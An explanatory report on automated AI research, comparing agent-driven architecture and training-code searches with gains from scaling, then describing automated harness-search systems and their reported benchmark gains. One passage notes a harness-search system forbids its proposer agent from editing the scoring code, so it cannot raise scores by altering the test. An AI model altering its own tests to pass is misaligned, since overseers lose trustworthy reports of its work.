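The comparison also held the number of training tokens equal, but not training time or memory. All five new architectures train more slowly than DeltaNet, at 68% to 82% of its speed, and need 42% to 99% more memory. In the time each took to train, DeltaNet could have processed 21% to 48% more text. Some or all of the 0.97 points might disappear if training time were equal.

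Xu and colleagues also report that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. That number counts every design that beats a fixed threshold, so it could keep rising even if the best design never improved.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the gains transfer by distilling the successful DeltaNet variants into design rules and applying them to three other architectures at 340 million parameters. GLA, initially the weakest of the three, gained 2.05 points, while Mamba2 gained 0.35 and HGRN2 gained 0.14. The researchers attribute the smaller gains partly to Mamba2 and HGRN2 already being heavily optimised.

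How the search prepares and checks its proposals also matters. With the same language model and 120 attempts each, ASI-Arch produced valid designs in 37.4% of attempts, compared with 8.3% for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system for evolving code. The lowest training loss was 4.10 for ASI-Arch and 4.35 for OpenEvolve; the DeltaNet baseline's was 4.39. However, when Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the origins of the components in the 105 best designs, it classed only 6.6% as original and attributed the rest to the literature notes or earlier experiments.

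A more recent search used a stronger model to propose designs, started from a better architecture and compared the designs more fairly. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) set up a team of 16 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had a written background in a different discipline, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems. The team started from Gated DeltaNet-2, a 2026 design, and could make 80 proposals, 63 of which led to a trained and tested model with 150 million parameters. Every model got the same training compute, so an architecture that needed more compute per token was trained on less text. The team also rejected any design that took at least 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline.

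The winner adds a second, simpler memory to Gated DeltaNet-2. It stores context that is useful for every query, and it learns from each prediction error before the main memory does. Liu and colleagues retrained it at 1.3 billion parameters and compared it with the baseline at both sizes:

| Test | Baseline, 150M | New design, 150M | Baseline, 1.3B | New design, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
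| LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.60% | 43.29% | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Synthetic retrieval | 25.79% | 29.76% | 66.86% | 67.29% |

The new design is better on all four tests at the larger size, so the discovery carried over. The perplexity gains shrank, from about 3% to 2% on WikiText, and the advantage in synthetic retrieval fell from 4 points to less than half a point. But common-sense accuracy went from slightly below the baseline to almost 2 points above it. All the architectures used the same optimiser settings, so tuning each one separately might widen or narrow these gaps.

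The scores that guided the search improved far more than the final test scores. During the search, a simplified retrieval measure rose from 28.91% to 50.00% for the winning design. On the full retrieval test, in which the model has to generate the answer itself, the score rose by only 4 points. The choice of objective also changed what the search found. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search with perplexity as the only goal, the new winner had a much lower LAMBADA perplexity (46.40) but did worse than the original winner on the other three tests.

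### Agents that edit the training program

An agent with access to the whole training program can change the architecture, the optimiser, the settings and the low-level code. In mid-2025, agents were still poor at making such changes. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agent starts from the code of one record and has to reproduce the speed-up of the next. Agents running on the reasoning models R1 and o3-mini fell short of the human speed-ups, even when given a detailed description of the changes to make. Both models are now well out of date, so the result is useful mainly as a baseline for later results.

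In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released "autoresearch", which is much simpler than ASI-Arch. An agent repeatedly edits a single file of about 630 lines that contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop. After each edit, it trains the model for five minutes and keeps the edit only if the validation loss falls.

Karpathy applied the method to nanochat, his own project for training small language models, which he considered fairly well tuned already. The agent ran about 700 experiments in two days, and Fortune (2026) reports that it found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a model with twice as many layers. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, reports that the time needed to match the performance of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The improvements therefore carried over to the larger model, although both models are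 tiny by current standards.

Each training run saves 13 minutes, so if the two-day search ran on the same machine as the final training run, it would take about 220 runs to recover the time spent searching. The search makes economic sense if its findings also apply to much larger models, which this experiment did not test.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as research or tuning. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that if agents only adjust numbers within a fixed architecture, they offer little that classical tools don't. A chart from Karpathy's repository, reproduced by Garry's List, shows a smaller run with 83 experiments and 15 kept changes. Most of the kept changes are to settings, such as a smaller batch, a longer cool-down of the learning rate, or a higher learning rate for the embeddings. The smaller batch helped because it fitted more training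 steps into five minutes, an advantage that may not carry over to longer runs.

Bayesian optimisation could probably have found many of these values too, but someone would first have had to list the program's settings and their ranges. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) automated most of that step by parsing the autoresearch script to extract 14 hyperparameters, though choosing the ranges still took some expertise. Such a list covers only what the program already contains. According to adlrocha, one of the agent's finds was that nanochat applied no regularisation to the value embeddings, a part of the model. An optimiser could tune the strength of that regularisation only if someone had thought to list it.

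The second round went further beyond tuning. In an exchange with rfw300 on Hacker News, Karpathy wrote that he had told the agent to take inspiration from modded-nanogpt, the code behind the speedrun. The agent did more tuning but also added new architectural features, some of which helped, and training time fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. The two rounds together cut training time by 18%. Part of the second gain came from ideas that people had already worked out for a similar model, which the agent imported at Karpathy's suggestion. The other commenter asked whether the lower validation loss also made the model better in general, a fair question given what happened when Liu and colleagues searched on perplexity alone.

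Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had already produced a gain at full scale. In this system, Gemini models propose changes to a program, and an evolutionary search keeps the versions that score best. Alexander Novikov and colleagues reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had improved on a rule that Google's engineers had designed for production use, which splits large matrix multiplications into blocks that suit the chip. The new rule made these operations 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The operations therefore took up only about 5% of the training time, so speeding them up could not have saved more than that.

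The largest speed-up comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The model repeatedly rewrites and times the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The article does not include the number of attempts the models made or any test of the faster code on a larger model.

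### Why a slow starting point inflates a speed-up

A speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one, so it depends as much on the old code as on the skill of whoever improved it. Suppose the best achievable version of a program takes 10 seconds. An agent that starts from a careless version that takes 520 seconds can achieve a 52-fold speed-up. If it starts from an expert's 13-second version, it can achieve at most a 1.3-fold speed-up, even though it ends up with the same program.

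The speed-ups from separate fixes also multiply. If the starting code leaves the processor idle half the time, does every calculation twice, and uses a number format that needlessly halves its speed, fixing all three makes it eight times faster. A 52-fold speed-up takes fewer than six such doublings. Production code for large training runs has few faults of this kind left, because they would waste millions of dollars. The chips' peak arithmetic rate also limits the gain. A run that already uses 40% of that rate can be sped up at most 2.5 times without changing the calculations or their precision.

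Anthropic makes the same point in a footnote, warning that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and should not be taken as a real-world training speed-up. The human result supports this, since code that one person can make four times faster within a working day was far from optimised. By contrast, automated search cut nanochat's training time by only 11% after about 700 experiments, and Gemini's by 1%.

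Every model started from the same code, so the rise from 3 to 52 still shows that Anthropic's models became much better at this kind of optimisation within a year, though not that training became 17 times cheaper.

Anthropic's article also describes a search in which Claude agents worked on an open research problem, how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents were measured by how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

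## How do these gains compare with more training compute?

An extra point of accuracy or an 11% shorter training run is hard to judge without knowing what the same researchers, or others working on the same task, gained by making the model larger. Only a few studies of automated search allow that comparison. Most date from 2019 to 2021 and use models that are now obsolete, but work from 2025 and 2026 helps to interpret their results.

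### EfficientNet

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, separated search from scaling. They first searched for a small image-recognition network, scoring each candidate by accuracy × (F/T)^(−0.07), where F is the number of arithmetic operations per image and T is a target of 400 million. A candidate that needs twice the operations has to be about 5% more accurate, in relative terms, to get the same score. They then enlarged the winner, EfficientNet-B0. A small grid search on B0 suggested multiplying the depth by 1.2, the width by 1.1 and the image resolution by 1.15 for each doubling of compute. They enlarged two hand-designed networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50, in a similar way.

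| Network | Operations per image (billions) | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.3 | 72.0% |
| MobileNetV2, enlarged | 1.3 | 77.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 76.0% |
| ResNet-50, enlarged | 16.7 | 78.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 (searched) | 0.39 | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B4 (B0 enlarged) | 4.2 | 82.9% |
| EfficientNet-B7 (B0 enlarged) | 37 | 84.3% |

B0 is slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 and uses about a tenth of the operations. Enlarging B0 to B4 raises the operations to ResNet-50's level and adds 5.8 percentage points of accuracy. B7 uses almost nine times as many operations as B4 and adds another 1.4 points.

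B0's advantage converts into a compute-equivalent gain (the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match it) as follows:

1. B0 reaches 77.1% with 0.39 billion operations.
2. ResNet-50 goes from 76.0% at 4.1 billion operations to 78.8% at 16.7 billion. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale of compute, it would reach 77.1% at about 7.1 billion.
3. The gain is 7.1 / 0.39, or about 18.

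The same steps with MobileNetV2 give a gain of only about threefold, because its curve reaches 77.1% at about 1.2 billion operations. MobileNetV2 is the fairer baseline because B0's main building block comes from it, so most of the 18-fold gain over ResNet-50 was available before the search began. Even the threefold figure may be too high, since Tan and Le credit their results to better training settings as well as to the architecture and the scaling rule. Both conversions assume that all the networks process the same number of images during training.

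*Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) updated the training of the older ResNet design. Better training methods raised a ResNet-200's accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small architectural changes already in common use raised it to 83.4%. Lowering one hyperparameter, weight decay, added 1.5 points once the other training techniques were in place, more than the two architectural changes combined. The new recipe uses more compute because it trains for 350 epochs instead of 90. The longer training lowered accuracy by half a point until the researchers added techniques against overfitting.

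The updated ResNets matched the accuracy of EfficientNets and trained 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on TPUs, Google's AI chips. One matched EfficientNet-B6's 84.0% accuracy with 1.8 times as many operations per image, but each training step took 1.1 seconds instead of 3.0. Tan and Le's search had minimised operations, but this did not make EfficientNet run faster than the ResNets. EfficientNet's layers do little arithmetic for each number they move through memory, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

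The scaling rule is partly to blame, because it leads to very large images in the bigger versions. Bello and colleagues made EfficientNets faster for a given accuracy by enlarging the images more slowly, though the updated ResNets still beat them. They also found that the best way to enlarge a network depends on how long it trains. Making it wider worked best in runs of 10 epochs and making it deeper worked best in runs of 350, so a rule inferred from the short runs would have been wrong for the long ones.

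### Two searched transformers

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Le and Liang, 2019) used an evolutionary search to improve the transformer, mainly for translation. The resulting model matched the original "big" transformer while using 37.6% fewer parameters. If compute per word is proportional to the number of parameters, that is a compute gain of 1 / (1 − 0.376), or about 1.6 times. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the search at up to $150,000 on 200 TPUs.

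At full size, the Evolved Transformer's advantage was small. It scored 29.8 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) on English-to-German translation. *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports 29.2 for a well-trained ordinary transformer and 29.7 for a network found by random search among the sub-networks of one large model. That network was nearly the same size as the Evolved Transformer.

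*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) tests whether such advantages last as models grow. It compares over 100 models, covering ten architectures and sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, all trained for the same number of steps on the same web text. The table shows the losses of the ordinary and the Evolved Transformer at five sizes. The last column is the compute-equivalent gain, calculated by interpolating along the ordinary transformer's curve, as for EfficientNet. A value below 1 means the ordinary transformer needs less compute to reach the same loss.

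| Size | Transformer: loss (relative compute) | Evolved Transformer: loss (relative compute) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 (1.21) | 2.45 (1.31) | 1.0 |
| Small | 2.02 (3.70) | 2.04 (4.23) | 0.8 |
| Base | 1.75 (11.4) | 1.79 (10.2) | 0.9 |
| Large | 1.61 (34.3) | 1.62 (49.3) | 0.6 |
| XL | 1.49 (63.8) | 1.55 (71.3) | 0.7 |

At the largest size, for example, the Evolved Transformer's loss of 1.55 is halfway between the ordinary transformer's losses at the Large and XL sizes. The ordinary transformer would therefore need about 47 units of compute to reach that loss, while the Evolved Transformer used 71.

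The searched design breaks even at the smallest size and needs about 1.5 times as much compute at the largest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because Tay and colleagues trained every architecture with the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule, and on a different task from the one that guided the search. Still, anyone who adopted the design for a large language model because of its results on small translation models would have wasted compute.

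Hand-designed alternatives had the same problem, often to a greater degree. A transformer variant based on lightweight convolutions had a loss 0.03 higher than the ordinary transformer's at the smallest size and 0.26 higher at the largest. Loss also did not always predict usefulness. The largest Funnel Transformer, which shortens its input from layer to layer, had the same loss (1.61) as the ordinary transformer one size smaller, but scored 68.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 78.3 for the ordinary transformer.

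*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) is the strongest result for automated search from this period. It searched over programs made of basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Each candidate had the same training budget, so a change that slowed down every training step could still win if the model learned enough more per step. The search started from copies of the transformer because 78% of random programs of the same length broke down within five minutes of training. It tried about 25,000 candidates.

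Two changes account for most of the improvement. One squares the output of the activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer), and the other adds a small convolution to the attention mechanism to mix neighbouring tokens. The search also found a much wider inner layer, which helped a great deal at 35 million parameters. Because this change was less effective in larger models, So and colleagues left it out.

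The headline result is that Primer needed 4.2 times less compute than T5, a well-known Google transformer, at about 500 million parameters. So and colleagues also compared it with a version of T5 that included three improvements from earlier papers, and this comparison says more about the search itself:

| Target perplexity | Original T5 | Improved T5 | Primer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 TPU-hours | 4,600 | 3,800 |
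| 12.69 | not reached | 16,500 | 8,300 |

Earlier improvements had already cut the compute needed to reach a perplexity of 13.25 by a factor of 3.4, and Primer reduced it by a further factor of 1.2 (4,600 / 3,800). At the lower perplexity, Primer reduced the improved version's compute by a factor of 2.0 (16,500 / 8,300).

The gain rises with the target because the model size is fixed. As training continues, a model of a given size approaches the lowest loss it can reach and improves more slowly, so the baseline needs more and more compute to match a slightly better model. Such comparisons can be "gamed", as So and colleagues acknowledge, by training the baseline for longer than makes sense, which is why they copied T5's published training setup. When they instead chose the best model size for each compute budget, among models of 23 to 385 million parameters, Primer reduced the compute needed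 by about the same factor at every budget.

Primer kept more of its advantage in a larger model than the Evolved Transformer did. With 1.9 billion parameters and a third of the training compute, it matched an ordinary transformer on 21 of 27 language tasks, did better on five and did worse on one. The search took about 30,000 hours on an older generation of TPUs, including the final retraining of the 100 best candidates. Training the ordinary transformer took 72,000 hours, so a two-thirds reduction saves 48,000 hours on that run alone, more than the search used.

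Scaling a model can lower its loss far more than automated search does. In 2026, a team of GPT-6 Astra agents found a linear-attention design that lowered the loss on WikiText (calculated as the logarithm of perplexity) by about 0.03 at 150 million parameters and 0.02 at 1.3 billion. Increasing the baseline model from 150 million to 1.3 billion parameters lowered its loss by 0.78, about 25 to 40 times as much.

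### A tuning gain, and the growth of training compute

For hyperparameter tuning, the AdamW example from the 2025 optimiser comparison will serve, in which two changed settings lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. With the Chinchilla floor of 1.69 and an exponent of 0.15, the conversion is:

1. The reducible loss before tuning is 3.298 − 1.69 = 1.608.
2. After tuning it is 3.263 − 1.69 = 1.573.
3. The cut is 0.035 / 1.608, or 2.2%.
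4. The compute-equivalent gain is (1 − 0.022)^(−1/0.15), or about 1.2.

Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 in their own experiments, where the floor was 1.9. With those values, the gain is about 1.3. The gain would be larger from a worse starting point, such as the GPT-3 recipe.

Gundlach and colleagues cite growth in training compute by a factor of 4.1 a year for notable models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the factor at about five for frontier models. At 4.1 a year, a g-fold gain is worth 12 × ln(g) / ln(4.1) months of growth.

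| Search result | Baseline | Compute-equivalent gain | Months of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW with tuned warm-up and batch size | The same recipe before these changes | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Primer, at a perplexity of 12.69 | Improved T5 | 2.0 | 6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | MobileNetV2, enlarged | 3 | 9 |
| Evolved Transformer, largest size | Ordinary transformer | 0.7 | None (a loss) |

These savings are worthwhile when a training run costs millions of dollars, but each is a one-time gain. To keep pace with the growth in compute, search would have to find another fourfold gain every year on top of all the earlier ones.

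### How fast algorithms improve overall

Other estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher. They estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls as methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated a factor of about three a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated about six, with a range of 1 to 50. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimated 16 to 60 for "catch-up" progress, meaning the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capabilities.

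These figures cover everything that human researchers did to use compute better, including new architectures and better data, so they can't be used to predict what an automated search over a fixed learner will find. They are also very uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten, and most of the progress might come from better data.

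Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, describes a small-scale test of that possibility. It compares the effects of two changes: moving from GPT-2's model recipe to that of OLMo-2, an open model, and moving from OpenWebText, a 2019 dataset of about 9 billion tokens, to the far larger and better-filtered datasets of 2025. The change in data accounted for most of the improvement, although the article calls it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. A small test would understate the benefit of any model change that helps mainly at large scale. Still, if data quality is a major source of progress, a search that holds the data fixed cannot find those gains.

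### Which innovations pay more at larger scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the sources of that gain by testing the main innovations on small models and adding published estimates for those they could not test. They could account for a factor of only about 76.

Their explanation is that two of the innovations are worth more in larger runs. The first is the move from LSTMs to transformers. The second concerns how to divide a training budget between model size and data. An influential 2020 rule, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, put most of any increase into model size. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow equally. Following the older rule costs little in small runs but more and more in large ones. Extrapolated to the compute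 of a large run in 2023, the gains are:

- 352 times for the move from LSTMs to transformers
- 3.7 times for the new division of the budget
- 2.6 times for everything else in their tally, including mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token

Together these make a factor of about 3,360, and the first two account for 88% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other innovations they tested, such as new activation functions and normalisation methods, each gave less than a factor of two. The choice of optimiser also gave about the same multiple at every scale in their runs. Automated searches have mostly found small refinements like these.

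The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the result at 2023 scale is a long extrapolation, and a small error in the measured exponent changes it considerably. Gundlach and colleagues say they did not tune LSTMs at every size as thoroughly as the field has tuned transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap between the two.

By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted several formulas to past language models and found that changes in the scaling exponents contributed almost nothing. But newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to tell a gain that grows with compute from one that grows with time. Controlled experiments avoid that problem, so they are better evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, though the size of that advantage in 2023 remains a guess.

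When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

Automated search has to use small models to test many candidates, and an innovation like the transformer may show only a modest gain in small models. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse in small models and better in large ones. A search that keeps only the candidates that perform best in short runs would discard these algorithms.

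### Can search replace scale?

A gain can most simply replace training compute when it is the same at every budget. If Primer halves the compute needed for a given loss, a developer can reach that loss for half the price. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends this reasoning to the whole field and argues that developers with small budgets eventually catch up with the frontier, because advances in hardware and algorithms reach them too. In its account, they catch up even if some advances help large runs more, as long as some progress continues to spread. It concedes that companies may keep their best methods secret, which would slow this down.

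The opposing view is that better algorithms need more compute to be useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two models of AI progress. In the usual one, capability is the product of algorithmic quality and training compute, so a large improvement in algorithms raises capability even if compute stays the same. In the other, an extreme case, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Automating AI research would then quickly produce good ideas, but many of them wouldn't help until training runs got larger.

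The evidence that algorithmic advances can become more valuable as training scales up comes mainly from transformers and the Chinchilla rule, both of which people discovered. Automated search has yet to produce an advance whose value clearly grows with the size of the run. Primer's compute saving stayed about constant once the model size was right for each compute budget, the Evolved Transformer's advantage became a disadvantage, and the 2026 linear-attention design had mixed results as the model grew. So far, search over learners has at best reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. A developer can use that saving to train with less compute, but one who wants the most capable model will use it to train a larger network, as Tan and Le did.

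## How does automated search over a harness work, and what gains are reported?

Developers often can't retrain a model, because another company holds the weights or because training costs too much. They can still change the harness.

### One round of search

Current methods run much the same loop. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, use one of the simplest versions:

1. The model attempts every task in the search set with the current harness. The system saves the harness code, the scores and the traces, which are full records of the prompts, the model's replies and its tool calls.
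2. A proposer looks through these files for the causes of failure. In this case it is Claude Code, a coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6.
3. The proposer writes one or more new harnesses, each a single Python program.
4. The system discards programs that fail a basic check, scores the others on the search set and saves the results beside the old ones.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the search keeps the best candidates and runs them on the test tasks.

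A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

Diagnosing a failed run is difficult because the cause may be a fault in the harness or a limit of the model. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, suggest a practical way to tell them apart. If the model's reasoning identifies the right file and the right fix, but the editing tool rejects the format of the edit, the harness is at fault. If every tool works and the model still gets the fix wrong on every retry, a new harness probably won't help, so the search should focus on other failures.

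The proposer needs the traces to make such distinctions. In the most demanding of the *Meta-Harness* experiments, it read a median of 82 files per round. Lee and colleagues also tested the proposer without raw traces on text classification. With only code and scores, its best harness reached 41.3% accuracy on the search set. Adding summaries written by a language model didn't help (38.7%), but access to the raw traces raised the best result to 56.7%. This is one comparison on one type of task, but the gap is large, and the median candidate improved by about as much as the best one.

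Even a well-informed proposer predicts the side effects of its edits poorly. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the proposer list the tasks each edit should fix and the tasks it might break. The system checks these predictions in the next round and reverts edits that didn't work. About 34% of the predicted fixes came true, roughly five times the rate of random guessing. The proposer predicted only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke, about twice the random rate. A search therefore has to retest tasks that already worked, which takes a lot of compute.

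*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system of the same name that limits this expense by testing in stages. On GAIA2, a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks on a simulated smartphone, each round starts with six training tasks. The proposer diagnoses the failures, edits the harness and reruns the same six. The new version goes on to 65 validation tasks only if the score improves. Afterwards, a language model compares the runs from before and after the edit and records what the edit fixed, what it broke and why. The next candidate can build on any earlier version or combine edits from several.

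In round 20 of the GAIA2 search, validation accuracy fell to 33.8% because of a new hook, a script attached to a tool the model used constantly. The search went back to the version from round 13, which had scored 67.7%, added proven fixes and reached its peak of 72.3% in round 27. When Park and colleagues removed the validation tasks and the written lessons, the search returned a harness that scored 50.6% on the test tasks, below the starting harness's 53.0%.

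### From prompts to whole harnesses

Early systems searched over much less than this. DSPy, which Omar Khattab and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets a developer write a pipeline of model calls and specify only the inputs and outputs of each call. It then runs the pipeline on training examples, keeps the runs that end in good answers and inserts them into the prompts as worked examples. MIPRO, a later optimiser from the same line of work, also searches over the instructions, using Bayesian optimisation, a method common in hyperparameter tuning. Both leave the pipeline itself as the developer wrote it.

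*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also changes only the prompts, but it uses text as well as scores. It runs a candidate on a small batch of tasks, then gives a language model the prompt, the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages. The language model rewrites the prompt for one step of the pipeline. If the new version does better on the same batch, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool of candidates.

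GEPA chooses which candidate to edit next using a rule meant to keep the search from settling too early on one approach. For each validation task, it finds the candidates with the highest score. It then drops any candidate that another one matches or beats on every task, and picks randomly from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each is best. A prompt with a mediocre average therefore stays in the pool if it solves a task that no other candidate solves, and later edits can build on what made it work.

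In 2024, researchers began to search over the structure around the prompts. Archon, by Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues, searches for the best arrangement of known techniques, such as sampling several answers and ranking, criticising or merging them. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu and colleagues had a language model write entire agents as code, drawing on an archive of its earlier designs. AFlow, by Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, also represents a workflow as code and uses a tree search to decide which earlier workflow to modify next. The models in those experiments are now obsolete, so these systems matter mainly for their methods.

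According to Shah and Kathrotia, this generation still left most of an agent's harness fixed, including the code that shortens a long history, runs the tools, or decides when the agent may stop. The 2026 systems can edit those parts too. Lin and colleagues store seven kinds of component as separate files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs between the model's steps), skills, sub-agents and long-term memory. The proposer can't change the scoring code or the model's settings, so it can't raise the score by altering the test or increasing the model's reasoning effort.

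The proposer may not make full use of a larger search space. Park and colleagues distinguish edits to executable code from edits to text, such as prompts and reminders. When they gave the proposer no guidance on the kinds of edit available, 91.5% of its edits changed only text. AutoSaddler therefore has the proposer edit code early in the search and text later. The code edits fixed 55% of the failing tasks in their batch and broke 8% of the working ones. The text edits fixed slightly more (58%) but broke 17%. They probably broke more because a new prompt rule can affect every task, while a bug fix in one tool affects only the tasks that use it.

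### One edit in detail

The HotpotQA question about the film *Blow Out* shows what a successful edit changes. Kim and colleagues used the Meta-Harness method with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the model that answers the questions. The search could run for 20 rounds with up to two proposals in each. The starting harness came from the GEPA experiments and works as follows:

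1. It searches Wikipedia with the question itself. The search tool, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.
2. The model summarises the passages.
3. The model writes a second query, based on what it has learned so far.
4. The harness searches again, and the model summarises the new passages.
5. The model answers from the two summaries.

In the *Blow Out* case, the model repeated the question in step 3. A keyword search for the same words returns mostly the same passages, so the second search was wasted. The article on the producer was never retrieved, and the system reported that the sources didn't mention who produced the film.

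The optimised harness instead searched for the name found in the first search, and this led it to the article in 125 of 128 attempts. Both harnesses were limited to four model calls, two searches and seven passages per search. Qwen3-8B could already answer the question when it had the article, but repeating the old procedure would hardly ever have found the article.

GEPA had already corrected the same weakness by changing only a prompt. The original prompt for the second query was a one-line instruction to produce a query from the question and the first summary. For a different model, GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA expanded this line into detailed instructions to look for what the first search had missed and not to rephrase the question. In one of the new prompt's examples, the question is about the population of a whole region but the first search has found only a small parish, so the second query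 should name the region.

Two separate searches, using different models and different kinds of edit, arrived at the same fix, which makes the fix more likely to be sound. The agreement also suggests that the starting harness had a flaw so obvious that a person would probably have noticed it after reading a few traces.

### Reported gains

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA, a prompt search method, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that has the model attempt each task several times and shifts its weights towards the better attempts. They tested both with Qwen3-8B on six tasks, including multi-step questions, mathematics and instruction following. GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%. GRPO used 24,000 attempts, while GEPA used as few as about 700 (35 times fewer). GEPA also improved on its starting prompts by 13%, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimiser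 at the time.

This is good evidence that prompt search learns faster from a small number of attempts, but not that its eventual maximum performance is higher. The paper notes that reinforcement learning often uses up to hundreds of thousands of attempts, so 24,000 is a short run. GEPA also had more information per attempt, because it used traces and written feedback, while GRPO used only a score.

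The 2026 systems search over more of the harness and mostly work on longer tasks. SWE-Bench Pro contains programming tasks from real software projects, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 contains 89 tasks that an agent must complete on a command line. If a search began from several harnesses, the table shows the best starting harness. The last column shows whether the final score comes from tasks the search had not used.

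| Method | Benchmark | Model | Starting harness | Before | After | New tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSaddler | GAIA2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Benchmark's default agent | 53.0% | 62.0% | Yes |
| AutoSaddler | SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-agent | 37.3% | 46.9% | Yes |
| AutoSaddler | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminus 2 | 40.0% | 50.0% | Yes |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.4, high effort | One shell tool | 69.7% | 77.0% | No |
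| Meta-Harness | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 76.4% | No |
| Meta-Harness | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Terminus-KIRA | 33.7% | 37.6% | No |
| Meta-Harness | Text classification | GPT-OSS-120B | ACE | 40.9% | 48.6% | Yes |
| Meta-Harness | Olympiad mathematics | Average of five models | No retrieval | 34.1% | 38.8% | Yes |

Scores from different studies are not comparable, even on the same benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Terminus 2 harness scores 62.9% on the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard but 40.0% on the 40 tasks that Park and colleagues kept for testing.

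The size of a gain depends on the starting point, as with hyperparameter tuning. Terminus-KIRA is a version of Terminus 2 that engineers improved by hand. On the leaderboard tasks with Opus 4.6, Meta-Harness ended 13.5 points above Terminus 2, but Terminus-KIRA was already 11.8 points above it. On the 40 test tasks, AutoSaddler beat Terminus 2 by 10 points and Terminus-KIRA by 2.5, which is a single task. Neither search did much better than the engineers, but AutoSaddler began from Terminus 2, so it matched their work on its own, which is useful to anyone without a team to do it.

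The gain in mathematics has a similar explanation. The harness that Meta-Harness found looks up similar solved problems, and it raised accuracy by 4.7 points over a model with no retrieval. Plain BM25 retrieval alone raised it by 3.4 points, so the search contributed the remaining 1.3. Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held out, but they used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the winning harness.

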